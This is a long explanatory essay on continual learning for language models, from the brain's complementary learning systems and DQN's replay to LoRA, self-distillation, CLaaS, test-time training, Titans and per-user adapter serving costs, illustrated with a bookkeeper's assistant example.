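The brain has to deal with all three, and the well-known theory of complementary learning systems proposes how. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published it in 1995, arguing that the brain needs two kinds of learning. In *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016), Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated the theory.

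The slow system is the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which gradually builds general knowledge in the connections between its neurons. It changes in small steps because any one experience is an unreliable sample of the world, and small steps average over many experiences. But animals must learn some things from a single experience. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole and needs to avoid that place from then on. Forcing this lesson into the neocortex through large changes could disrupt what the animal knows about less dangerous creatures, which would be another case of catastrophic forgetting.

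The fast system is the hippocampus, which gives even very similar experiences separate patterns of activity so that they interfere less with each other. Later, part of a pattern can bring back the rest, so seeing the watering hole can bring back the memory of the lion. The hippocampus is not enough on its own, because its capacity is limited and keeping experiences separate makes it harder to learn what they have in common.

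In replay, the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences, often during sleep, and the neocortex gradually learns from them, mixed with other memories. This fits the case of Henry Molaison, who kept much of what he had learned long before his operation.

The direct evidence for replay comes mostly from rodents. Some hippocampal neurons fire when a rat is in a particular place, so researchers can tell from their activity which route the rat is taking. When the rat rests or sleeps, the same neurons fire again in the same order, about 20 times faster. Disrupting the brief bursts of activity that contain this replay impairs the rat's later memory.

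Replay is also selective, favouring routes that led to rewards. It can join pieces of different journeys into shortcuts that the rat has never taken. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus gives extra weight to rare but important events. For example, a child who has met many friendly dogs and then one vicious one should not judge dogs only by their average behaviour. They add that this weighting could go wrong, as in post-traumatic stress disorder, where repeated reactivation may make one terrible experience dominate.

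One finding forced a change to the theory. Rats took several weeks to learn where in an arena to find food that matched each of six flavours. They could then learn two new pairs of flavours and locations in a single trial each, and they still remembered them after researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. They did not learn as quickly in an unfamiliar arena. The neocortex can therefore learn quickly when new information fits what the animal already knows. An artificial network similarly learned quickly about a new bird that could fly. It learned much more slowly about a bird that could swim but not fly, and it had to be trained on the old examples as well to avoid forgetting them. A changed filing deadline is like the second bird because it contradicts something the assistant has learned.

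More recent work supports parts of this picture in people. Maya Geva-Sagiv and colleagues reported in 2023 that electrically stimulating epilepsy patients' brains during sleep, in time with rhythms near the hippocampus, improved their recognition of pictures seen the evening before. In the same year, Weinan Sun and colleagues argued from computer models that the brain should not pass every memory to the neocortex, because learning from unpredictable details makes general knowledge worse. They proposed that memories transfer only when this helps with new cases. On that view, one client's year-end might stay in the fast store permanently, while skill at finding errors in ledgers would belong in the slow one.

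In the theory's terms, the weights of today's assistants resemble the neocortex, and their files of notes are a crude hippocampus. The assistants lack a way to train the weights on what the notes contain, since even Anthropic's "dreams" only rewrite the notes. If the theory applies to machines, improving the notes would not be enough without that training.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems that the theory applies to artificial networks. McClelland and his colleagues developed the theory partly from studies of how artificial networks fail, including McCloskey and Cohen's work on forgetting, so using the brain as evidence that artificial networks need two systems is partly circular. The replay recorded in rats is independent evidence, but brains also have limits that computers lack. A computer can keep an exact copy of every conversation, and may not need to move much of that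 record into the weights if it can find the right part when needed.

### What DQN borrowed

DeepMind had used replay years before AlphaZero, in the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that DQN at first spent months losing 21–0 at Pong.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) explain why learning from each moment as it happens works poorly. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and what the program does now determines what it learns from next. If it mostly moves left, most of its new examples come from the left of the screen. If it then switches to moving right, its examples shift to the right too, and the weights can swing back and forth or get stuck.

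Experience replay breaks this cycle. After each action, DQN stores what was on the screen, what it did, how the score changed and what the screen showed next. It then trains on 32 stored experiences picked at random, so a single update can draw on many moments of play. The memory holds a million frames, a tenth of the training run, and new experiences overwrite the oldest.

A later version learned 49 games with the same design and settings for all of them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues report in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* that it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the games. It performed worse when they switched replay off.

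It is hard to say how much of this came from neuroscience. The 2015 DQN paper calls replay "biologically inspired" and cites the theory of complementary learning systems. Dharshan Kumaran, who worked on both DQN and the 2016 update of the theory, told R&D World that the memory buffer was "akin to the hippocampus". But *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits replay to a 1992 computer science paper by Long-Ji Lin, published three years before the theory.

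Hassabis also made DQN sound more like a brain than it was. He told Tan that it "replayed successful trajectories", but both DQN papers describe picking experiences at random. Mnih and colleagues listed this as a limitation because it treated important and trivial experiences alike. *Prioritized Experience Replay* describes a version that favours experiences from which the network has more to learn, and which did better than random replay on 41 of 49 games. Favouring such experiences is closer to what the hippocampus seems to do, although an experience can be worth learning from because it went badly.

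The bigger difference is how the memory is used. An animal can use its memory of the lion the next day, long before its neocortex has absorbed the lesson. DQN uses its stored experiences only for training, not for choosing actions, so it can't act on something that has happened once until many small updates have changed its weights. The bookkeeper's assistant is more like the animal in this respect because it can quickly recall what is in its file of notes, but it lacks DQN's slow learning from stored experiences.

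DQN also trained a separate network for each game. Replay stabilized training within a game, but it did not have to prevent a network from forgetting earlier games.

### From games to general models

Hassabis told Tan that the reasoning of today's leading models revives ideas that AlphaGo pioneered. The clearest example is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A model tries a mathematics problem many times, the program marks the answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one such result in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero started as an ordinary text predictor, and this training raised its score on a difficult American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%.

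R1-Zero, like AlphaZero, learns from the result of each attempt, but it has no tree search. DeepSeek's researchers tried to add one and had difficulty, partly because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of chess.

DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closer to the mixture Hassabis has in mind. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and writes proofs in Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It took up to three days on a problem, during which it generated variations of the problem, tried to prove them and trained on the results. It was therefore learning on the job by updating its weights. But this training targeted one contest problem at a time, and Lean provided perfect rules and a clear score, which most work lacks.

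David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in April 2025 that AI should go much further in this direction. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they wrote that learning from human data was approaching its limits. They expected future agents to learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of from short, separate conversations. Rewards would come more from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, than from people's opinions of an answer.

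Their best evidence was AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. That is impressive, but it comes from mathematics, and the essay reports no experiment with an agent that learns for months in the messier settings it describes. The bookkeeper's assistant could learn from some measurable effects, such as whether the ledger balances or the tax authority issues a fine. But the fine might arrive a year after the mistake, with little evidence of which of a thousand actions caused it.

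### Oak Lab and the big world

Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build systems of this kind. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab and explained their plans on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). The conversation was partly a sales pitch, since Sequoia is an investment firm and Sutton mentioned that he had talked to the hosts that day about investing.

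Sutton finds the term "continual learning" odd, because to him all learning is continual. His main argument is the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds can't each hold a complete model of the other. Any agent must therefore rely on approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep adjusting as it moves.

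The bookkeeper's office is a good example of a part of the world that nobody could have covered in training. But the hypothesis only implies that an assistant must adapt to the office, which it could also do by keeping notes. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context window, but he argues that weights must change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine anyone learning this from a written note.

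Sutton and Javed also doubt that simulators can fill the gap. When one of the hosts said that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator and keep correcting it. He wants agents to learn their own models of the world and correct them from experience. Sutton said that Go and mathematics were easier because "we know the model", and that nobody had yet built a system that learns a model and then plans with it. That claim is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned models of board games and Atari games and planned with them. Javed's narrower claim that no system plans with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself is more defensible.

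Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes that the system learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. The system would also keep adding new units with random incoming weights, as in continual backpropagation.

The two-weight example helps to show why he needs both. The model had solved task A, with input (1, 1) and target 2, and then trained on task B, with input (1, 0) and target 3. Separate step sizes alone would not have saved A. Only w₁ affects the error on B, so it must rise from 1 to 3 however small its steps are. Now add a unit that computes x₁ − x₂. Its output is 0 on A and 1 on B, so its outgoing weight *u*, which starts at 0, can help with B and has no effect on A. Training on B then divides the needed correction of 2 between w₁ and *u* in proportion to their step sizes:

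- With equal step sizes, each rises by 1, and the output on A goes from 2 to 3.
- If the step size for *u* is nine times as large, *u* rises by 1.8 and w₁ by only 0.2. The output on A is 2.2, and B is solved.

This makes the solution look easier than it is. A unit with random incoming weights would rarely separate A from B so neatly, and the system would have to learn which step sizes should be large before it encountered B.

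Oak Lab has so far described plans but no results. Sutton hopes to have a "massively superior" form of continual learning within a couple of years. The long-term target is a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology because just storing that many weights would probably take more power.

Javed also doesn't think developers could simply apply these algorithms to an existing model. The system has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge, so they would need to train a new foundation model from scratch. He expects performance to get worse before it gets better, and thinks large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept this. If he is right, Hassabis's plan to add continual learning to his existing foundation models will be harder to carry out than it sounds.

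Javed does regard the programming tool Cursor as a partial success. It collects data on how people use its code suggestions and updates the weights of the model behind them. But it pools data from many users into one large batch and updates one model for everybody. Javed would rather teach his own copy something specific, without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

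## Methods that update a language model after release

Researchers can already do some of what Javed wants, at least with small models. Their methods differ in which weights they change, what signal guides the change, and how long the change lasts.

### A small addition to the weights

The most direct approach is fine-tuning, which means training a released model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are grids of weights. For a matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA uses

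W = W₀ + BA

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

The saving comes from choosing a small *r*. One matrix in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns:

- full fine-tuning trains 12,288 × 12,288 ≈ 151 million weights;
- LoRA with *r* = 4 trains 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304.

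Hu and colleagues applied LoRA to two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, so they trained about 19 million weights for a model with 175 billion. The trained weights take up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for full fine-tuning. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on most of their tests.

A small *r* also limits what BA can add. With *r* = 4, it can only add mixtures of the same four patterns to a matrix's output, whatever the input. That seems enough to adapt a general model to one task, but it is less clear that it would be enough for years of accumulated experience.

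LoRA determines where a change goes, but the developer still has to supply a training signal. The change lasts as long as someone keeps the file that contains it. Subtracting the added matrix product BA from the weights restores the original model exactly, but the model can still forget things while the change is in place.

### Changing only the slots that a fact uses

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by changing far fewer weights at a time. Their model has 1.3 billion weights, and a memory layer replaces one of its ordinary layers. The memory layer has a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up the few dozen slots that match best and mixes their contents into its calculation.

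Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes a lot of forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The method therefore looks for slots that the new fact uses heavily and other text rarely uses. It gives each slot a score:

score = (the slot's share of all lookups in this batch) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and *n* is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 batches use gets log(1,001/1,001) = 0, so it ranks last for an update. The logarithm is about 4.6 for a slot that only nine batches use. Gradient descent then updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

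The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and measured how much worse it became at a separate set of questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods. Part of the advantage came from using a simpler optimiser, but the model still forgot less with sparse memory finetuning when all three methods used the same optimiser.

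The experiment also gives some idea of where a fact is stored. Different wordings of the same fact typically had 100 to 500 slots in common. The model needed to change only 25 slots to learn that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. A fact stored this way still can't be looked up and corrected like an entry in a ledger, but it is much closer to that than a change spread over a billion weights.

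Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval already handles facts like these well. They hope the method will extend to skills such as programming, but they did not test this or whether it can replace an outdated fact, such as an old filing deadline. Their model had its memory layer from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds such layers to models that other developers have already trained, and also reports little forgetting.

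### Teaching a model with its own better answers

The bookkeeper's assistant wrote "March" on Monday, when the correction was in its context window. Self-distillation uses the answers a model gives with extra information in its context to train it to answer the same way without that information.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student gets only a question *x*. The teacher gets the question and a demonstration *c*, such as an expert's answer. The student writes an answer *y*, and training reduces the average of

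log [p(*y* | *x*) / p(*y* | *x*, *c*)]

over the student's answers. The top of the fraction is the probability that the student gives to its answer, and the bottom is the probability that the teacher gives to the same words.

Suppose the student gives December a probability of 0.9 and March 0.1, while the teacher, with the correction in its window, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. (In practice, the researchers got the best results from a variant that averages over the teacher's predictions instead.)

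The method seems to cause less forgetting because the student trains on its own text, and the teacher's answers are similar to what the model would have written. By one standard measure, the teacher was about half as far from the original model as a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers was.

Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model with seven billion weights three skills in turn: using software tools, answering science questions and medical reasoning. It kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on. In a separate test, they taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended:

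| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91% | 100% |

Indirect questions might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, without naming a disaster. Self-distillation did well on them, which suggests that the model had learned more than a set of answers to repeat. The method did almost as well as retrieval that always finds the right passage, which real systems sometimes fail to do.

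Training with self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and the method depends on how well the model learns in context. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with three billion weights, but better by four points at seven billion and by seven points at 14 billion. The researchers suggest training on user conversations in the future, so they have not shown that the method works with a passing remark from a bookkeeper.

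A follow-up, *iSDFT* (2026), calls the original method a "maximum-plasticity" choice because it pulls the student all the way to the teacher's answer. If the correction were wrong, for example because the bookkeeper mistyped the month, the method would train the model to repeat the mistake.

#### Learning from feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, apply the same idea to a model's own failed attempts. Their method, SDPO, lets the model try a task first. The teacher is the same model with feedback added to its window, such as an error message from a program. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. With *f* for the feedback, the loss is

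Σ KL( p(next token | *x*, attempt so far) ‖ p(next token | *x*, *f*, attempt so far) )

where the sum runs over the tokens of the attempt and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In one example, the model wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The teacher disagreed with the student mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

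Ordinary reinforcement learning gives much less precise guidance. GRPO, a popular method, has the model try each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that task.

On recent programming problems, SDPO raised the score of a model with eight billion weights from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The model's average score on four unrelated tests fell by about one point, a slightly smaller drop than with GRPO. As with Shenfeld and colleagues' method, stronger models gained more, and one of the smallest models did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

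### Learning while people use the model

These experiments all separate training from use. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that trains a model while it is working. The name stands for "continual learning as a service". The system runs two processes at once:

1. The model handles conversations, and the system stores each one with a reward from an automatic checker.
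2. A second process waits until it has enough stored conversations, picks some at random and uses them to update a LoRA addition.
3. The system loads the updated addition into the running model, which uses it from then on.
4. After a set number of updates, the system discards old conversations.

Step 2 is experience replay, as in DQN. It lets the model learn several times from a conversation that happened only once, but by then the model has changed since that conversation. The update therefore increases

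min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

summed over the tokens. A measures how much better or worse than expected the token was. ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. If ε is 0.2 and a good token has already become twice as likely, the clipping stops the old conversation from pushing it any further.

The test was adversarial. The model had to follow a set of complicated rules while another AI model tried to talk it into breaking them and changed its tactics as the defender improved. The defender, Qwen3-8B, went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20:

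| Method | Rules followed at the end | Success on scenarios still to come |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Examples kept in the context window | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| CLaaS with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| CLaaS with SDPO | 75.2% | 61.2% |

Changing the weights worked far better here than filling the context window with past examples, which didn't help. Replaying past conversations was also important. With a simpler learning method, performance improved as the system kept conversations for longer, up to 25 updates, but became unstable when it kept them for 50.

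This is probably the closest experiment to what Hassabis means by learning "out in the wild", though it covers only one task and one model, and the conversations were simulated. It also needs a checker that can determine whether the model followed the rules, and no such checker exists for the bookkeeper's letters.

### Weights that change as the model reads

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it processes an input. The weights that change are called fast weights. In the basic version, the model turns each token into a key and a value, and updates the fast weights W so that the key leads to the value:

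W ← W − η ∇L(f_W(key), value)

L measures how far the output f_W(key) is from the value, and η is the step size. The training signal comes from the text itself, so nobody has to provide answers or rewards.

Earlier versions usually needed a new kind of model, trained from scratch. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use a matrix that ordinary language models already have, the last one in each feedforward block. They leave the block's other two matrices fixed, which *Select-TTT* (2026), a later paper, calls the "slow weights". The model reads text in chunks of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens. After each chunk, it updates the matrix by

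W ← W + η VᵀZ

Z contains the block's internal signals for the tokens in the chunk, and V contains information about the tokens that follow them. If "year-end" comes before "March" in a document, the update links the signal for "year-end" to "March". When a similar signal appears later, the matrix adds some of the pattern for "March" to its output. For a signal of length 1 and a step size of 0.5, it would add half the pattern. It would add almost nothing for an unrelated signal.

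Feng and colleagues gave the same extra training to two copies of a four-billion-weight model, one with fast weights and one without. On a set of long-context tests, the copy with fast weights scored 77.0% at 128,000 tokens and the other scored 74.8%. At 4,000 tokens, the copy with fast weights scored half a point lower than the other. The gains were similar or smaller for two larger models.

"In-Place Test-Time Training" calls its method a step towards continual learning, but the fast weights return to their original values at the end of each document. The reset prevents one document from affecting the next, but it also means the assistant would write "December" again on Friday. Hou and colleagues treat persistence as the key distinction among methods that work during use. By that standard, the method is closer to a better context window than to lasting learning, even though it changes the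 weights. For what Hassabis wants, a change to the weights also has to last.

### Google's Titans and Hope

Google researchers have worked on similar ideas. Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni introduced Titans at the end of 2024. It adds a small neural network that serves as a memory and learns while the model reads. For each token, the memory's weights M change according to

S ← aS − b∇L  
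M ← (1 − c)M + S

The gradient ∇L is large when the memory predicts a token's value badly, so surprising material changes the memory most. S carries some of that surprise over to the next tokens, since important details often follow a surprising event. The term (1 − c) makes old contents fade. The model learns to set *a*, *b* and *c* as it reads. In tests that involved finding a detail in a text, Titans worked with more than two million tokens.

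In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general theory, which describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. An ordinary language model has only the two extremes. Its attention mechanism responds to every new token, while its feedforward blocks, which hold much of its long-term knowledge, never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues point out that the brain works on many timescales in between.

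Their "continuum memory system" fills the gap with a series of blocks that update at different intervals. Block *i* collects gradients for Cᵢ steps and then changes by

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − η Σ ∇L

If C were 1,000 for one block and 1,000,000 for another, the first would adapt quickly and soon overwrite what it had learned, while the second would change slowly and retain it for longer. When a fast block loses information, a slower one may still have it, so the model can partly recover it.

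Hope, their test model, combines these blocks with a version of Titans that also learns how to change itself. *VisionHOPE* (2026) describes this part as five connected memories, which store content, produce the keys and values, and control how fast the model learns and how much it retains. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results for Hope in learning new languages, answering questions about new documents and handling long texts. But a rule that changes itself can become unstable, and the method worked for images only after *VisionHOPE* limited the size of the updates.

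Behrouz and colleagues' theory borrows heavily from neuroscience, and they distinguish between the brain's rapid storage of new memories and later replay. Surprisingly, they deal only with rapid storage, not the replay that Hassabis emphasised to Tan.

### Eight methods on one small model

It is hard to compare these methods from their inventors' own tests, which use different models and tasks. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* put eight methods through the same series of tests, nearly all on Qwen3-8B:

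| Method | What it updates |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The model's instructions, by trying out revised versions |
| ACE | A "playbook" of written advice |
| SFT | All the weights, by ordinary fine-tuning |
| SDFT | All the weights, by self-distillation |
| GRPO | All the weights, by reinforcement learning |
| SDPO | All the weights, from better and worse answers |
| Cartridges | A compact, trainable stand-in for a long text |
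| In-Place Test-Time Training | Fast weights |

GEPA's large gain in finance vanished, and only SDFT finished at or above its starting level in all three new subjects. Cartridges and In-Place Test-Time Training forgot less than the prompt-based methods but learned little.

When facts changed, GEPA learned the new ones best, scoring 0.24 after the last of three updates, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO learned less but kept its older knowledge better. SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved.

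That last result needs a large qualification, given in the paper's appendix. Many of the "changed facts" were only changes in Wikipedia's formatting. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for partly correct answers, SDFT no longer lost any unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO did, reaching about 0.22 on the last update, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The evidence still supports the finding that self-distillation struggles to replace old facts, but not that it damages other facts.

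**Noisy trends.** The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training with GRPO made these predictions worse. A share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the report, so GRPO often rewarded bad reasoning. With SDFT, accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but this is weak evidence because each year had only 50 test reports, and random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6% of the time.

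An agent did tasks in a simulated email program where each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. With an ACE playbook, its success rate on three-step tasks rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. This agent ran on a larger model, with 32 billion weights. The playbook came from only 25 to 30 tasks, with no separate set held back for testing, so some of the gain may come from advice about the test tasks themselves. Qwen3-8B went from zero to 40% on three-step tasks after fine-tuning on the larger model's successful attempts, so it learned from a better model's experience rather than its own.

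#### What the comparison tested

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* cites Hübotter and colleagues' paper for SDPO, but its SDPO results come from a different method. It calls SDPO "sequential DPO", and its appendix describes a procedure like DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Hübotter and colleagues' method, the version that did so well in CLaaS, uses the model's own reaction to feedback as its training signal instead of such pairs.

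The comparison also changes SDFT, though it discloses this. In the modified version, the teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage, so training pulls the student back towards its earlier answers. Unsurprisingly, this version had trouble replacing old facts. The comparison groups it with "stability-anchored" methods, which is almost the opposite of how *iSDFT* describes the original SDFT.

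Training was also short, with 500 examples and about 16 updates per stage. The researchers warn that the results are not a definitive ranking and may differ for larger models or for models that reason before they answer.

### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues removed the training algorithm in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and asked it to improve itself. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

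A session starts with a report on how the model fails at a set of practice problems in mathematics. The model can then write code that reads or replaces its weights, examine its own internal signals, and run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original. One of its tools changes a matrix W to

W − α uuᵀW

where *u* is a direction of length 1 in the model's internal signals. This weakens whatever W writes in that direction by a fraction α. With α = 1, it removes that part of the output completely.

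The model's best edit, made without any training algorithm, raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems that it had not seen. Smaller models in the same family could not improve their accuracy this way, and the one with nine billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The edit did not teach the model any new mathematics. The original model's main failure was that it sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. On one problem, it wrote the same sentence 549 times and never answered. The edit made such loops less common, so the model could finish more of the problems it was already able to solve. Fixing a fault like this can help a model across many tasks, but it does not give the model the new knowledge that a particular task may require.

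Fan and colleagues say that accuracy "only rises" over eight consecutive sessions, but every session started from the original weights. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight, and each edit it did submit replaced the previous one, so the eighth session's success did not build on the second's.

Learning over months would require the same weights to hold hundreds of changes that don't damage one another. The model would also have to detect gaps in its knowledge, which is harder than detecting that it has written the same sentence 549 times. Fan and colleagues also showed that the model could partly repair a copy of itself after they overwrote some of its weights with noise. This was another single fault with a single cause, and the repair restored an old ability without adding a new one.

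### Users, facts and skills

The methods look quite different when judged by what the bookkeeper might want from them:

| Method | Remembering a user | Taking in new facts | Acquiring new skills | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Possible with a file for each user | Yes, with heavy forgetting | Yes, for a chosen task | Until someone removes the file |
| Sparse memory finetuning | Not tested | Yes, with little forgetting | Not tested | Permanent |
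| Self-distillation | Not tested | Good with new facts, weaker at replacing old ones | Three in a row | Permanent |
| CLaaS | Not tested | Not tested | One, with an automatic checker | Until the next update changes it |
| In-Place Test-Time Training | Within one document | Within one document | Little sign of it | Until the document ends |
| Titans and Hope | Not tested | Promising for Hope | Promising for Hope, in new languages | Longer in slower blocks |
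| Self-rewriting | No | No | Makes better use of an existing skill | Permanent |

The column for remembering a user is nearly empty, even though Hassabis was talking about a personal assistant when he said that the technique had not been cracked. This may be because notes already work fairly well and a single remark provides very little training data. To teach their model one trivia fact, Lin and colleagues filled a batch of 64 examples with different wordings of it. Software could do the same with a remark such as "the year ends in March", but a line in a file would be simpler and easier to correct. Giving each user separate weights would also have to be worth the cost.

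Changing the weights makes more sense for skills, which are hard to write down. A system like CLaaS would be suited to learning to find the wrong entry in a ledger, because a program can check whether the books balance, and SDPO could use the details of each failure as feedback. But CLaaS learned from only 100 simulated scenarios, and a bookkeeper with 80 clients might work through 100 ledgers in little more than a month.

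## Cost, testing and privacy when a model keeps changing

Even if the bookkeeper's assistant could learn to check ledgers from a month of real work, the company behind it might not want it to. The company's customers now all share one set of weights, which its staff tested before release. If the model learned from its users, the company would lose some of the benefits of this arrangement. How much it lost would depend largely on whether the learning changed one user's weights or everybody's.

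### What personal weights cost

To produce a token, a graphics processor (GPU) has to read the model's weights from its memory. For a single user, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies therefore answer many users' requests in one batch. The GPU reads each weight once and applies it to perhaps 256 conversations, so the reading time is shared among them.

This works only if the conversations share the same weights. A company could merge each user's LoRA addition, usually called an adapter, into the main weights. But that would create a separate model for every user, and, as Tran and Yu (2026) explain in *EpiLoRA*, the company could then no longer batch their requests. Serving systems instead keep the adapters separate and calculate

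output for user *u* = W*x* + BᵤAᵤ*x*

The first term uses weights that everyone shares, and only the second differs between users. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns:

- W has 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 weights;
- a rank-16 adapter has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144, or about 0.39% as many.

At two bytes per weight, the adapter for this matrix takes half a megabyte. A large model has hundreds of matrices, so suppose one user's full set of adapters takes 100 megabytes. A billion users would then need 100 petabytes, or 100 million gigabytes.

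The 100-megabyte figure is an assumption, and real adapters vary widely in size. *SPRInG* (2026) reports 6.2 megabytes for a small personal adapter of rank 8. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists rank-64 adapters ranging from 0.21 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B to 6.18 gigabytes for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The Qwen model is a "mixture of experts", which splits parts of the network into many specialised blocks, and its adapter has separate weights for each block. At these sizes, storing one adapter for each of a billion users would take from about 6 petabytes to more than 6,000.

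A large cloud company could keep 100 petabytes on ordinary disks, but GPU memory is much scarcer, and an adapter has to be there when its user sends a request. If one user in a hundred were active at once, their 100-megabyte adapters would fill a petabyte, the full memory of 12,500 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Chen and colleagues tested 256 adapters and found that when GPU memory had room for only a small share of them, the first token took hundreds of seconds to arrive for at least one request in 20, compared with a target of a quarter of a second.

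Even adapters that are already in memory slow the GPU down. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests on a model with three billion weights. Each step took 21.9 milliseconds with eight different adapters in the batch and 48.8 milliseconds with 128. If each user had their own adapter, a batch of this size could include 256 of them.

Several recent systems reduce these costs. For example, *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that places adapters on servers according to their size and how often people use them.

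| System | What it does | Reported gain over earlier ways of serving adapters |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAServe (Jaiswal and colleagues) | Groups adapters by size and demand | Up to twice the throughput, with up to 50% fewer GPUs |
| InfiniLoRA (Chen and colleagues) | Keeps adapters on a separate server | About three times as many requests within the time limits |
| LoRazor (Li and colleagues) | Stops using some adapters partway through a reply | Up to three times as many requests, with accuracy about 3% lower |
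| EpiLoRA (Tran and Yu) | Combines the adapter's arithmetic with the main calculation | 5% to 9% more throughput with 32 adapters, on seven of nine pairs of GPU and model |

All these gains are relative to other systems with adapters, so they don't show that a model with personal weights can cost as little to run as one without them. The workloads also differ from one in which each person has their own adapter. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a company with over a thousand adapters, where the five most popular received more than 70% of the requests for one model. A company can give five popular adapters their own servers, but it can't do that for every bookkeeper's personal adapter.

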